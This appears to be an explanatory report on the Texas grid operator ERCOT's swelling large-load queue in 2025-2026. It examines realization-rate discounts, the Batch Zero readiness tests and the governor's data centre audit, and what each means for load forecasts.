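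ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) noted that the queue shrank slightly in early March 2026 because some developers had cancelled projects. Later that month it jumped by 172 GW. According to LLI Radar, about 140 GW of the increase came from 137 requests that ERCOT added at once, which averaged about 1 GW each. Many came from Oncor, the transmission provider for Dallas and much of north and west Texas. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) reported that Oncor's requests pushed the total above 410 GW. A large part of the jump therefore reflects when the paperwork reached ERCOT, and is little guide to how many developers chose Texas that month.

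ERCOT's totals for the following weeks are hard to reconcile. Its April report gave 445.8 GW. New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* reports that Jeff Billo, ERCOT's vice president for interconnection, told the directors at the start of June that the queue had risen by about 28 GW since their April meeting, to 438 GW. That implies only 410 GW in April. The reports may use different dates or cover different years. Data centres made up almost 90% of the queue by June, according to *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026).

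*Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) gives the newest total, an estimated 474 GW in early August. This is more than five times the record peak and about twice the total of the previous November. It may be one of the last figures of its kind, because ERCOT planned to end the old way of tracking requests on 10 July, and Billo said that it would present different measures afterwards.

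### Why developers request more than they build

A company that needs one data centre may apply for several sites and build on the one that gets power first. If it applies for 1 GW in each of three places, the queue grows by 3 GW for a project that will use 1 GW at most. Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* attributes many of the requests to hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies) comparing sites in this way. It doesn't give a number, which would be difficult to establish because applications for the same project may go to different utilities. Senate Bill 6 requires companies to disclose duplicates, which should help, but someone still has to decide which of the three sites to leave out of the forecast.

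A $100,000 study fee is also small compared with the delay costs of up to $300 million per gigawatt implied by BloombergNEF's estimate, so a developer with even a small chance of needing the power has good reason to apply early. Many requests contain very little information. Billo told the directors that more than 300 GW had no studies, and that ERCOT sometimes knew only the megawatts, the date and a rough location, with no confirmed connection point. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Wants Better Information, Clarity from Large Loads* reported that collecting better information on the queue was a priority project for 2026.

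Many developers also plan to lease their building to a technology company but don't have a customer yet, and the project may depend on finding one. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* points out that a project can have land, an announced size and a place in the queue but still lack financing or a committed customer. If two developers are competing for the same tenant, both projects can be serious and one will still fail. Disclosure rules won't catch this double counting, because neither company has made a duplicate request.

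Even sites that open use less power than their developers asked for, at least at first. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) reports that, as of February 2025, data centres approved for 2,805 MW had never drawn more than 1,397 MW. These figures leave out most areas with city-owned utilities and cooperatives. Approvals for all large loads rose from 7,502 MW in ERCOT's October overview (ERCOT, 2025) to 8,926 MW in June 2026, while observed use stayed just under 4,000 MW. Developers install computers over several years and probably ask for some spare capacity, since a larger connection later would require another study. Low use in the first years therefore doesn't prove that a site will never need the rest.

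This last cause has the best evidence, because ERCOT can measure how much power a site draws. Nobody can measure how many projects are duplicates or will never find a tenant until developers withdraw them or sign contracts.

Developers have a reasonable answer to some of the criticism. They cannot submit a study that their transmission provider hasn't finished, and Billo acknowledged that some of the requests without studies may be stuck in the utilities' backlogs. Some of the 321 GW could therefore be well-prepared projects. Developers also have trouble signing tenants at this stage, because a technology company is unlikely to lease a building without knowing when it will have power. If Texas accepted only applications with a signed tenant, it would mostly favour hyperscalers that build for themselves.

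After the governor called for a halt in August 2026, some operators also tried to show publicly that they were serious. Patel (2026), in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*, reported that a growing group, including Skybox Datacenters of Dallas and the bitcoin miner Mara, had committed to the governor's standards for data centres. These promises do little to show which sites will open, since a company with a weak project has just as much reason to make them. Large deposits would be more informative, because a developer with three sites and one tenant would have to risk money on all three.

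## Discounting requests by what past projects used

The simplest way to correct an inflated list of requests is to multiply each request by a realization rate, the share of requested load in use by its planned date. If earlier data centres used half of what their developers asked for, the forecaster counts half of every new request. ERCOT corrected its 2025 forecast this way. In 2026 it offered the PUCT a similar correction, but the commission chose a different approach.

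### The 2025 forecast before and after

In April 2025 the transmission providers' figures implied a peak of 218 GW in 2031. ERCOT published a second version of the forecast at the same time that reached only 145 GW, Bay News 9 (2025) reported. According to ERCOT's *Long term Load Forecast RPG* (2025), a set of slides for transmission planners, ERCOT had to accept officer letters as reasonable and had limited data to check them.

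ERCOT made three changes to the providers' figures, all based on recent projects. It first moved every start date back by 180 days, which it gave as the average delay for projects due between 2022 and 2024. It then cut data centre load, except for cryptocurrency miners, to 49.8% of the megawatts requested, the average share that data centres due in those years had used at their peak. Finally, it cut all load that had only an officer letter to 55.4%, the share of officer-letter projects due in 2024 that had started to draw power.

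The last two factors multiply:

Counted load = requested load × 0.498 (if a data centre) × 0.554 (if it has only an officer letter)

A data centre with a contract therefore counts at 49.8% of its request, and one with only a letter at 27.6%. A factory with only a letter counts at 55.4%. A factory with a contract counts in full, so ERCOT assumed that every customer who signs a contract will open.

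If each stage of the 1,000 MW data centre from the previous section is due on 1 April, a 180-day delay moves it to 28 September, after the summer peak.

| Summer | Requested (MW) | After the delay (MW) | Counted with a contract (MW) | Counted with only a letter (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2029 | 600 | 200 | 100 | 55 |
| 2030 | 1,000 | 600 | 299 | 166 |
| 2031 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 498 | 276 |

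If each stage were due on 1 January instead, the delay would move it only to the end of June, and the summer peak would not change. The same 180-day delay can therefore push a project's load back a whole year in the forecast or have no effect, depending on the date its developer gave.

The 276 MW is an average over many projects, but this site will probably either open and use about 498 MW or not open and use nothing. The difference hardly matters for a statewide total, because the errors partly cancel out. It matters more to an engineer deciding whether to build a line to the site, because a line sized for 276 MW would be too small if the site opens and useless if it doesn't.

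According to *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a study by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues at the consultancy DNV and ERCOT, the adjusted forecast still had data centre load rising steeply, from 8.2 GW in 2025 to 37.9 GW in 2030, when it would be 27% of peak demand. If the weather of February 2021 recurred, total demand would reach 160.6 GW in 2031, 16 GW more than in a normal summer.

Two summers have passed since ERCOT made this forecast. The table compares it with the preliminary 2026 forecast, which had no such discounts.

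| Year | Adjusted 2025 forecast (MW) | Preliminary 2026 forecast (MW) | Actual peak (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 85,759 | – | 83,876 |
| 2026 | 94,650 | 112,371 | 91,134 |
| 2027 | 104,295 | 152,882 | – |
| 2028 | 121,543 | 221,379 | – |
| 2029 | 128,851 | 278,003 | – |
| 2030 | 138,944 | 319,650 | – |
| 2031 | 144,522 | 346,715 | – |

The adjusted forecast for 2026 was 3.9% too high, while the undiscounted one, made a year later, was 23% too high. This is good evidence for discounting, but it was not a hard test, because most of the 2026 peak came from customers who were already connected. Demand was forecast to grow by 8.9 GW from 2025 to 2026 and actually grew by 7.3 GW. A harder test will come in 2028, when the forecast rises by 17 GW in a single year.

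### The argument over the discounts

ERCOT needed the PUCT's permission to use the lower figures in its 2025 transmission plan, because its own rules required it to count the demand in officer letters in full. Oncor objected in its *Response to ERCOT's Request for Good Cause Exception* (2025), arguing that state law requires the PUCT, and therefore ERCOT, to defer to the utilities' forecasts.

Its practical objections were stronger. Oncor had about 137,000 MW of requests but included only 29,546 MW in its officer letter. To be included, a project generally needed at least two signs of progress, such as control of the site, a paid study fee or a signed agreement for early engineering work. ERCOT based its 55.4% figure on officer letters in general, so applying it would reduce Oncor's screened list by the same proportion as a list that another utility had barely checked.

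Oncor also warned that flat discounts encourage utilities to game the forecast. Suppose a utility vets its projects so well that 90% of them will open. If it reports 1,000 MW of data centres and the sites use about half of their requests, it can expect about 448 MW of demand, but the forecast counts only 276 MW after the discount. The utility can bring the counted total back up to 448 MW by adding about 620 MW of weak requests to its letter, which makes ERCOT's list of projects less reliable.

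Oncor overstated the size of the cut, however. It called the factors a "49.8% discount" and a "55.4% discount", but they are the shares that ERCOT keeps. Oncor said only about 7,000 MW of its shortlist would remain. Data centres made up 93% of the list, so ERCOT's method leaves about 8,700 MW. Oncor probably got its figure by treating the factors as the shares removed, which gives almost exactly 7,000 MW.

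South Texas Electric Cooperative, also a transmission provider, disagreed with Oncor and supported the discount in its *Comments on ERCOT's Request for Good Cause Exception* (2025). In its experience, officer letters often include project phases that come much later or never. It warned that planning for the full 218 GW could waste tens of billions of dollars, and that some areas would get too many lines while congestion continued elsewhere. Because transmission providers earn money from new lines, the cooperative's support is more persuasive than Oncor's opposition.

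The commissioners worried more about the arithmetic than the principle. ERCOT filed revised figures on 4 June 2025, one day before the vote (Haesler, 2025, *2025 RTP Load Update*). At the meeting, commissioner Courtney Hjaltman said that applying ERCOT's percentages gave "different numbers" and asked someone to walk the commission through the calculation (S&P Global, 2025). Readers cannot repeat the calculation from the published totals alone. The percentages apply only to new large loads, so readers would also need to know, for each year, how much of that load comes from data centres and how much has a contract.

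The version for transmission planning also changed after April, rising from 104 GW to 115 GW for 2027 and from 145 GW to 150 GW for 2031. It rose even though ERCOT had removed load reported by companies that own power lines but have no local customers. The increase may be because transmission planners usually start from a forecast for one-in-ten weather. The commission unanimously approved the lower forecast, for one year only.

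### How much power connected sites use

ERCOT reports each month how much of their approved power large loads draw at their combined peak. In July 2026, large loads with approval to draw 9,456 MW had a combined peak of 4,370 MW, or 46%. This is close to the 49.8% realization rate in the 2025 forecast, but it measures something different, and it is not the share of projects that succeed.

Suppose ERCOT has approved three sites of 1,000 MW each. The first has been running for years and peaks at 600 MW. The second opened last winter and draws 150 MW. The third got its approval last week and draws nothing. Together they use 25% of their approved power, although no developer has cancelled a project. Each new approval lowers the percentage at first, and it then rises over several years as the developer installs computers.

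ERCOT's *February TAC Report* (2026), prepared for its technical committee, gives 3,998 MW in use out of 8,876 MW approved, or 45%. The share fell to 43% a month later, according to ERCOT's *March TAC Report* (2026), because approvals had risen and use had fallen slightly. In July, both approvals and use rose.

The 46% figure would be much too high as a success rate for requests, because ERCOT approves a site to draw power only at the end of the process, so the calculation leaves out projects that failed earlier. It may be too low as an estimate of what the approved sites will eventually use, since some of them have only just opened.

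Adding up separate peaks also slightly overstates the sites' combined demand. In February the separate peaks totalled 3,998 MW, while the highest combined demand was 3,846 MW, or 4% less. Applying the same ratio to July would give a combined peak of about 4,200 MW, or 44% of approved load. The sites would contribute less than that to the summer peak, because the miners among them switch off on hot afternoons.

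The 5.9 GW in ERCOT's April queue report is higher because it counts all-time peaks. A miner that once drew 300 MW and now draws 100 MW adds 300 MW to the all-time figure and 100 MW to the monthly one. In April a further 3.2 GW had approval but was not operating, according to ERCOT (2026), so sites had at some point used about 65% of the approved power. The 65% is more useful for planning how much the lines may have to carry, while the monthly figure is a better measure of current demand.

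Rosenberg and colleagues followed 54 individual sites over time, using ERCOT meter readings that ran up to August 2025 and covered almost six years for some sites. On average, the highest demand a site had reached rose during the first one to two years and then levelled off at between 40% and 50% of its approved connection. This weakens the argument that sites use so little only because they are new. Developers of older sites seem to have kept a lot of spare capacity permanently.

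It is much less clear that this holds for the new sites. The sample contains 28 cloud data centres, 13 cryptocurrency mines, 7 buildings that rent space to several companies and only 6 large AI data centres. Sites with at least four and a half years of operation opened by early 2021, before the current AI boom. A company that has waited years for a gigawatt and filled the building with expensive AI chips has a strong reason to use most of its connection. If new sites reach 80% of their requests instead of 49.8%, the 1,000 MW site with a contract should count for 800 MW, and the 2025 method would undercount it by 302 MW.

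The start-up times in the study show that an average delay is of little use to a planner. The median wait between getting power and starting real computing was zero days, so at least three of the six AI sites started immediately. The mean was 248 days because a few took around two years.

### The option ERCOT filed in 2026

On 18 May 2026, in PUCT Project No. 59772, ERCOT proposed two ways to adjust the preliminary forecast. One was to apply a new realization rate, and the other was to wait for Batch Zero.

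For the new rate, ERCOT took the data centres and cryptocurrency miners that utilities had reported in its 2025 survey and that were due to connect by 1 March 2026. It then checked how many had done so. ERCOT's notice to market participants describes this sample but gives neither the rate nor the forecast that would have resulted.

The sample improved on the old one because utilities had reported its projects during the AI boom, at most about a year before the cut-off. That made them more like the projects in the new forecast than data centres planned for 2022 were. But a project due within a year usually has land, money and equipment already. A building planned for 2031 may have none of these, so there is no reason to expect the same success rate. Rosenberg and colleagues also criticise the 2025 factors on these grounds, because ERCOT applied the experience of projects due in 2022–2024 to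 ones due as late as 2032, which have more time to run into trouble.

A fixed cut-off also makes late projects look like cancelled ones. Suppose start dates are spread evenly over the year before 1 March 2026, every project opens exactly 180 days late, and ERCOT checks on that date. Only the projects due before early September 2025 will have opened, so the measured rate would be 51% even though every project eventually opens. Using that rate to halve the 2032 forecast would treat projects that open six months late as if they never opened.

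The 2025 figure of 55.4% probably had the same fault. If ERCOT counted at the end of March 2025 and projects ran 180 days late, a quarter of those due in 2024 would not yet have opened, even if none had been cancelled. A measured 55.4% would then mean that about 74% would eventually open. ERCOT had already moved all start dates back by 180 days, so it was partly discounting for the same delay twice.

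Late power lines can also delay projects. Oncor and South Texas Electric Cooperative both cite ERCOT's May 2025 filing for an average delay of about 220 days, rather than 180. Oncor argued that many of those projects may have been waiting for power lines. If planners use a forecast that assumes customers will be late, they may build the next lines late too, and the resulting delay would appear to confirm the forecast. ERCOT would have to follow each project until it opens or its developer withdraws, and record whether the building or the line was late, to separate the causes.

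Small samples add more uncertainty. If the 55.4% came from 60 projects, for example, chance alone would give a range of roughly 43% to 68%. The 1,000 MW site with only an officer letter would then count for about 210 to 340 MW. The data centre factor also seems to be an average across sites, without weighting for size. If a 10 MW site uses 90% of its request and a 1,000 MW site uses 10%, the average is 50%, but together they use only 11% of the megawatts requested.

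The biggest weakness appears when the 2025 factors are applied to the 2026 requests. The 2032 peak would be about 248 GW if every new customer had a contract, and about 187 GW if they all had only officer letters. Even the lower figure exceeds the 175 GW that ERCOT's chief executive told the Senate committee to expect. These estimates assume that the half-year delay puts each summer's new load midway between that year's figure and the previous one.

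A fixed percentage cannot correct for a surge in speculative requests. In one year the unadjusted forecast for 2031 rose from 218 GW to 347 GW. If most of the added requests are weak, a smaller share of the requested power will be used. But a percentage measured on earlier projects stays the same, so the discounted forecast still rises in proportion to the requests. This is a better reason to distrust the method than any error in the percentages.

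ERCOT and the PUCT's staff preferred Batch Zero, which judges projects individually, and the commissioners agreed on 18 June. According to ERCOT (2026), the commissioners thought Batch Zero would base planning on actual numbers. However, the placeholder for the national reliability assessment still contained the discounted large loads of 2025.

### Forecasts that do not start from the queue

An outsider can also compare the forecast with how quickly data centres have been built. Rosenberg and colleagues report that installed capacity in the ERCOT region grew from 5.8 GW to 9.0 GW between August 2024 and July 2025, while the whole United States added 13.1 GW. The preliminary 2026 forecast has Texas alone adding almost 60 GW of data centre demand in 2028, more than four times that national increase. Construction can speed up, but developers in Texas must compete with the rest of the world for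 chips and electrical equipment.

The same study also made its own forecast. The team checked a sample of projects against permits, satellite images, news reports and interviews with developers to estimate how much capacity would open by 2027. For later years, it took published national forecasts and used a statistical model to estimate Texas's share. In the central case, installed capacity rises from 10.2 GW in 2025 to 42 GW in 2030 and 48 GW in 2035. Demand from these sites at the summer peak is much lower, rising from 2.8 GW in 2025 to 14.1 GW in 2035, partly because miners switch off and partly because the team assumed that sites would keep using a small part of their connections. In the high case, peak demand reaches 17.4 GW.

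These figures are probably too low. The model was trained on a single year of changes, and the team's list of projects ended in July 2025, before most of the requests now in the queue were made. The model also predicts that growth will slow sharply after 2027, partly because Texas will get a shrinking share of new American data centres. But the study is useful for showing how far peak demand can fall below capacity. Data centres in Texas with a reported capacity of 48 GW could draw 14 GW at the peak.

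Market analysts also expect much less than the preliminary forecast. Ascend Analytics, which doubts there will be enough generation for most new large loads, puts the peak at about 120 GW in 2030. That is 13 GW above ERCOT's base forecast for that year and 19 GW below the adjusted 2025 forecast. Modo Energy lowered its forecast of the 2027 peak by 8 GW in one quarter because it expected the stricter connection process to delay data centres to later years, according to its *ERCOT Market Outlook Report* (2026). Haubert's *ERCOT Large Load* (2026) reports that Enverus counted projects individually and expected 55, totalling 21.7 GW, to qualify for Batch Zero. All three companies sell analysis to investors, who lose money on forecasts that are too high or too low, so the companies have less reason than the utilities to bias their forecasts in one direction.

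In each of the six weeks from late July 2026, ERCOT's weekly average peak load was above a record set in 2023, according to federal figures that DiGangi reported. ERCOT's generation in July was 7.7% higher than a year before, an average increase of about 5 GW. Data centres that run constantly should raise demand by about the same amount every month, but generation in May was only 1.6% higher than a year before, so hot weather must explain a good part of the July increase.

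The large loads on ERCOT's approved list account for very little of the growth. Their combined monthly peak had risen by only about 400 MW since the previous autumn. The list probably omits many older sites and those below 75 MW, so it is a poor measure of all data centre growth. But it suggests that the very large projects had hardly begun to affect demand by the summer of 2026.

Nationally, Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) concluded that the growth forecast to 2030 could be too high or too low, and that even cautious forecasts show faster growth than in recent years.

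PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois and has the same problem. It makes its own forecast and asks utilities to report large new loads that the forecast would otherwise miss. PJM's staff review the reported loads and can reduce them before adding them to the forecast, whereas ERCOT has to ask the PUCT for an adjustment. Unlike a flat percentage cut, this kind of review can account for a utility's record and a project's progress, but it still relies heavily on what the utilities know. AEP, whose Ohio utility is in PJM, halved its data centre forecast, but manufacturers in the state still considered it inflated, according to an article that Rosenberg and colleagues cite.

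## Sorting requests by readiness: Batch Zero and the governor's audit

A forecaster can also set tests for each project and count only the projects that pass. ERCOT's tests come from Batch Zero, its first joint study of large loads. The study is mainly meant to decide which sites may connect and how much power each can draw, but in June 2026 the PUCT also chose it as the basis for the official forecast. Governor Abbott's order of 3 August stopped the study four days before ERCOT was due to classify the projects.

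### Why separate studies failed

Suppose the lines in one area can carry another 1,000 MW. Two developers each ask for 600 MW there, the second while the first request is still under study. Engineers model each site without the other and find no problem, but together the sites would overload the lines by 200 MW. The engineers then have to repeat the second study with the first site included. If the first developer withdraws, that study is out of date again. With ten projects in the area, one withdrawal can make the other nine studies out of date.

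ERCOT argued for the new rules by citing repeated studies of this kind, a growing backlog and the need for transmission providers to coordinate with one another.

In a batch study, ERCOT models all the sites together and divides the 1,000 MW between them. Withdrawals still change the results, but ERCOT can account for them all at once. Developers learn how much power they can have and get 30 days to sign an agreement. ERCOT then runs a second study to determine which new lines the remaining projects need.

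### The tests for Base Load

Batch Zero sorts requests into three classes. Base Load keeps its place on the grid without another study, Studied Load competes for the remaining capacity, and Excluded Load waits for a later batch.

Base Load automatically includes sites that were drawing power by 10 July 2026, projects that had qualified for one of ERCOT's quarterly stability checks by 1 May, and projects that helped to justify the lines in ERCOT's 2024 plan for the Permian Basin. The rule sets no test of land, customers or money for the Permian projects, so they can count as Base Load even if their developers have done little since the plan.

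Most other projects need finished studies that are still valid. Their developers must also control the land, pay for the direct connection, provide financial security for wider grid upgrades and disclose any similar requests elsewhere. To show control of the land, a developer needs a deed, a purchase contract or a lease that runs for at least five years after the site reaches full demand. An option to buy isn't enough.

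Developers then have two options. They can attest that they have ordered all equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive, told the utility to start building the connection, and signed a customer for at least five years at full demand (or will use the power themselves). Or they can show that they have local permits, a binding contract with a builder for the whole site, and another for its substation. A weakness of the second option is that a developer can reach Base Load without a customer.

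These attestations are stronger evidence than the officer letters behind the preliminary forecast. The developer's representative, rather than the utility's, swears to the facts before a notary, and ERCOT can ask for documents or inspect the site. If a statement is materially false, or the developer doesn't answer, ERCOT removes the project.

The money test is weaker than it looks. The standard security is $50,000 per MW, or $50 million for a 1,000 MW site, and it falls to zero if earlier studies showed the site needs no wider upgrades. A parent company with a good credit rating can give a guarantee instead of cash. Suppose missing the batch would cost a 1,000 MW project $300 million, the upper end of BloombergNEF's delay estimate, and a developer who gives up loses the full $50 million. Posting the security is then worthwhile for any developer with more than a one-in-seven chance of building,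 because at those odds the expected saving (1/7 of $300 million) equals the expected loss (6/7 of $50 million).

### Valid studies and the argument over dates

ERCOT accepts studies without further review if the developer had finished them and signed the necessary agreements by 4 March 2026. It checks projects that reached this stage between then and 10 July one at a time, in date order. A study remains valid only if it includes every accepted project in its area. In the example of the two 600 MW sites, the second study would fail because it left out the first site, and the second project would drop to Studied Load.

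Much of the industry's lobbying was about these dates. ERCOT reported on 18 June that it had received more than 290 written comments on Batch Zero (ERCOT 2026). Crusoe, which builds AI data centres, wanted to move the March date to 1 June, and Satoshi Energy and Engie wanted 10 July. Schaper Energy Consulting warned against disrupting finished studies and signed agreements. The final rules are a compromise, with automatic acceptance up to March and conditional acceptance up to July.

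Another group of companies asked ERCOT to admit to Batch Zero any project that had an ERCOT reference number and had passed the criteria for the 2026 transmission plan. The preliminary forecast used the same criteria, so the change could have let in much of the forecast's 243 GW of new large loads. ERCOT left the change out of the final rules.

The PUCT approved the rules on 18 June, which gave developers only 22 days, until 10 July, to submit their evidence. Transmission providers had until 24 July to pass it on.

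### Three projects in Batch Zero

Suppose three developers each plan a 1,000 MW data centre that will draw 200 MW in 2028, 600 MW in 2029 and 1,000 MW from 2030.

Cedar's developer finished its studies and signed its agreements in January 2026. It owns the land, has ordered the transformers, has told the utility to start building, and has a long-term contract with a cloud company. It has also met the payment and disclosure rules, so Cedar qualifies as Base Load.

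Mesa's developer has an approved stability study, an option to buy its land and $50 million in security, but no customer or builder. Mesa counts as Studied Load, for which a land option is enough.

Pecan's developer has given its utility a size, a date and a rough location. Nobody has started a study, so Pecan is Excluded Load.

Cedar receives the lower of the amount in its agreement and the amount its studies showed the grid could serve. For Mesa, ERCOT calculates how much the grid can reliably serve in each year from 2028 to 2032, then applies two rules. An allocation may not fall from one year to the next, so ERCOT reduces a higher earlier year to match the later one. Any allocation below 100 MW becomes zero, except that for requests of 100 MW or less, the minimum is 90% of the request. The figures for what the grid can serve at Mesa are invented.

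| Year | Each project's request (MW) | Cedar receives (MW) | Grid can serve at Mesa (MW) | Mesa receives (MW) | Pecan receives (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 200 | 200 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 2029 | 600 | 600 | 500 | 450 | 0 |
| 2030 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 450 | 450 | 0 |
| 2031 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 450 | 450 | 0 |
| 2032 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The grid could serve 500 MW at Mesa in 2029 but only 450 MW in 2030, so Mesa gets 450 MW in 2029. The rule stops ERCOT from promising power it would have to take back. Mesa's developer must still sign an agreement after seeing these figures, and may decide that a site with no power until 2029 isn't worth building.

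Pecan can't draw any power from the grid until ERCOT has studied it in a later batch. In June 2026, ERCOT expected to open applications for the next batch in summer 2027.

### The decision to count only Base Load

Approving Batch Zero didn't by itself change the forecast. In a separate decision on 18 June, the PUCT told ERCOT to base the adjusted forecast on Base Load, as ERCOT reported in its June newsletter. The forecast for 2032 would therefore include Cedar's 1,000 MW and nothing for Mesa or Pecan.

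The preliminary method would count 3,000 MW if utilities reported all three projects. The 2025 discounts would reduce that to about 1,050 MW if Cedar had a contract and the others had only officer letters. This total is almost the same as the Base Load figure, but the discounts spread the demand across three sites, one of which may never have a data centre. ERCOT made a similar argument in May, when it called Batch Zero "a firmer starting point" because the study ends in a transmission plan that companies can build.

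Batch Zero also keeps a surge in speculative requests from raising the Base Load forecast, which applying a fixed percentage to all requests cannot do. If a hundred more developers like Pecan's apply, the forecast stays the same.

The main argument against the decision is that Base Load measures how much power developers have arranged to take, and existing sites use only about half of the power they arranged. Unless ERCOT applies a further discount, the forecast will be too high for the projects it counts.

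It will also leave out some projects that eventually open, including some Studied Load and some data centres that nobody had proposed by July 2026. This matters little for 2028, because almost any site opening by then would already need to be well advanced, but by 2032 a project could have gone from first proposal to full operation. If a Base Load project depends on a new line that isn't in ERCOT's list of planned projects, and the transmission provider hasn't given a better date, ERCOT assumes that the line will open in 2034, which takes the project's demand out of the forecast altogether.

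These errors partly cancel out. If Cedar and Mesa both open and use 49.8% of the power they requested, they will draw 996 MW in 2032, close to the forecast of 1,000 MW. The statewide total could also be accurate by chance, even if the figures for individual areas are badly wrong. A better forecast would count Base Load at the amount it is likely to use and add a share of Studied Load.

The PUCT also accepted a delay, which seemed minor before the governor's order. ERCOT could have applied a realization rate in June, but the Base Load figure was not due until mid-August.

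### The governor's order of 3 August

Abbott ordered the PUCT and ERCOT to audit the data centres in the queue and to hold back approvals until the audit was finished. *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026) put the number of projects at nearly 2,000 and described a growing public backlash against data centres. Abbott said he ordered the audit because some companies had failed to answer a PUCT survey about their use of water and power. He wrote that any project that failed the audit "must be denied connection to the Texas grid".

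ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day. It also stopped giving large data centres and cryptocurrency mines the final approval they need to draw power. The halt doesn't cover factories, or data centres below 75 MW, which get their approval from the local utility.

Under the order, developers can keep building, but their large sites can't start drawing power from the grid. News reports called the order a moratorium. The law firm Gibson Dunn disagreed in part, writing in *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) that it is "not a moratorium on data center development". The firm also noted that the governor's letter set no timetable for the audit.

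Companies that had already done what ERCOT asked were hurt first. Seventeen large loads had passed every step except the last and were due to start by the end of 2026, according to slides ERCOT (2026) prepared for the PUCT's August meeting. Their combined peak demand would reach 6,608 MW over five years.

BloombergNEF's estimate that the order could delay 49.8 GW is much larger. Patel reported it on 6 August, two weeks before ERCOT presented its plan to finish the audit in December. ERCOT expected six more large loads (1,959 MW) to start in early 2027 and up to 17 others (6,874 MW) that spring. These bring the total to only 15.4 GW, which the sites would take years to reach. The 49.8 GW estimate is therefore too high for a pause that ends in December, but it is more plausible as the amount at risk if the audit delays the whole Batch Zero study.

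Public support came from companies with a strong interest in keeping the process moving. Data centre operators accepted the governor's standards, and Patel reported that power companies endorsed ERCOT's batch framework. The main objection to the order is delay. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies warned that the Texas legislative session "could delay things further", according to Utility Dive (2026). The order also creates a fairness problem, because a developer with a finished building has to wait for an audit of hundreds of projects that may be years from opening.

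### What the audit asks

The audit was much narrower than the order suggested. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) reports that ERCOT limited it to the projects in Batch Zero, about 250 to 300 of them, with roughly 200 GW of future demand. ERCOT also decided to question medium-sized data centres and miners about their effects on local communities. In April there were 157 of these, with about 8,766 MW. Together the two groups account for the more than 400 customers reported in *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (Weber, 2026).

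The audit has two parts. In the first, ERCOT checks whether each large load in Batch Zero that isn't yet drawing power meets the rules for its class. Evidence can include purchase orders for equipment, signed contracts with customers, and bank statements showing that the security exists. ERCOT may also inspect sites that are due to start before April 2027. Developers can explain inconsistencies, but projects that fail or don't respond lose their place in Batch Zero.

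ERCOT had already planned spot checks of this kind. Its general counsel, Chad Seely, told the PUCT that the governor's letter moved the checks "to the front of the line", ahead of the engineering study. This clearly improves the forecast, because under the original timetable ERCOT would have produced an official figure in August from sworn statements it had barely begun to check.

The second part is a community impact review. The governor asked about tax breaks, power and water use, cooling, ownership, and what developers are doing to limit the effect on their neighbours. ERCOT published its survey questions on 18 September (Weber, 2026, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*). The answers may influence what the legislature does next, but they are weak evidence of whether a project will open, since even a speculative project can have an excellent water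 plan.

By 20 August ERCOT had reviewed 290 of the computer models that developers must submit to show how their sites would respond to faults on the grid. Only about 18% were acceptable at first. Some may have failed because of their format, since developers had submitted their data in very different ways. The rules gave developers 24 days to correct mistakes. ERCOT had also received 41 requests for exceptions to the entry rules, and it refused to pursue the 21 that came from projects without a qualifying study.

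The order changed most of the dates that mattered for the forecast:

| Step | Date before the order | Date after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Classification of projects | 7 August 2026 | Conditional on 3 September; final after verification |
| Adjusted load forecast | Mid-August 2026 | After final classification |
| Audit reports | – | 10 December 2026 |
| PUCT meeting on the reports | – | 17 December 2026 |
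| Batch Zero study results | 9 April 2027 | Later, with no new date set in August |

The PUCT approved the first changes on 20 August. ERCOT's *PUC Approval of Good Cause Exceptions Relating To Batch Zero Process* (2026) explains that projects with a conditional Base Load classification could still enter the quarterly stability checks. Without this exception, sites due in the first half of 2027 would have missed their start dates even if they passed the audit. ERCOT then missed its new 31 August target for conditional classifications by three days because it needed more time to check the data.

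In August, ERCOT didn't ask for a new deadline for the main study, but Seely said of the existing one, "We will not have the study done by April 9, 2027." The final transmission plan, which ERCOT had promised for autumn 2027, will probably be late too.

### The September classifications and the missing forecast

On 3 September ERCOT told transmission providers how it had provisionally classified each project. According to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026), a project could still lose its place if it failed verification, left faults in its computer model uncorrected or needed an exception that the PUCT refused. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) warned its clients that developers who had applied for Base Load but received Studied Load had only three business days to dispute the decision.

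Ionic Digital, a computing company, received provisional Base Load status for a 466 MW expansion in Ward County, West Texas. It plans to raise the site's demand to 700 MW by the end of 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Ionic Gets Provisional ERCOT Status for 466-MW Texas Expansion*. The expansion no longer has to compete with Studied Load for capacity, but Ionic still needs to pass the audit and get final approval before it can use the power.

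ERCOT's notice gives no megawatt totals for the three classes. In June ERCOT expected a little over 100 GW to qualify as Base or Studied Load, but the projects facing the audit in August totalled about 200 GW. Enverus had expected 55 projects to qualify, and about five times that many faced the audit. Either the tests were easier to pass than ERCOT and Enverus thought, or many of these projects will fail verification. The remaining 270 GW or so of the 474 GW queue was outside the audit and will mostly have to wait for a later batch.

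*ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026) reports that in mid-September ERCOT gave estimates for the new data centre projects in Batch Zero. These were provisional because ERCOT had postponed the final classes until after verification. It had also postponed the official forecast to wait for verified Base Load rather than publish a less accurate figure.

On 7 December the audit was still not out. The Dallas Focal's *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (2026) reported that ERCOT would release it later that week. Going by ERCOT's August schedule, this meant there was still no final total for any class and no official forecast to replace the preliminary 367,790 MW.

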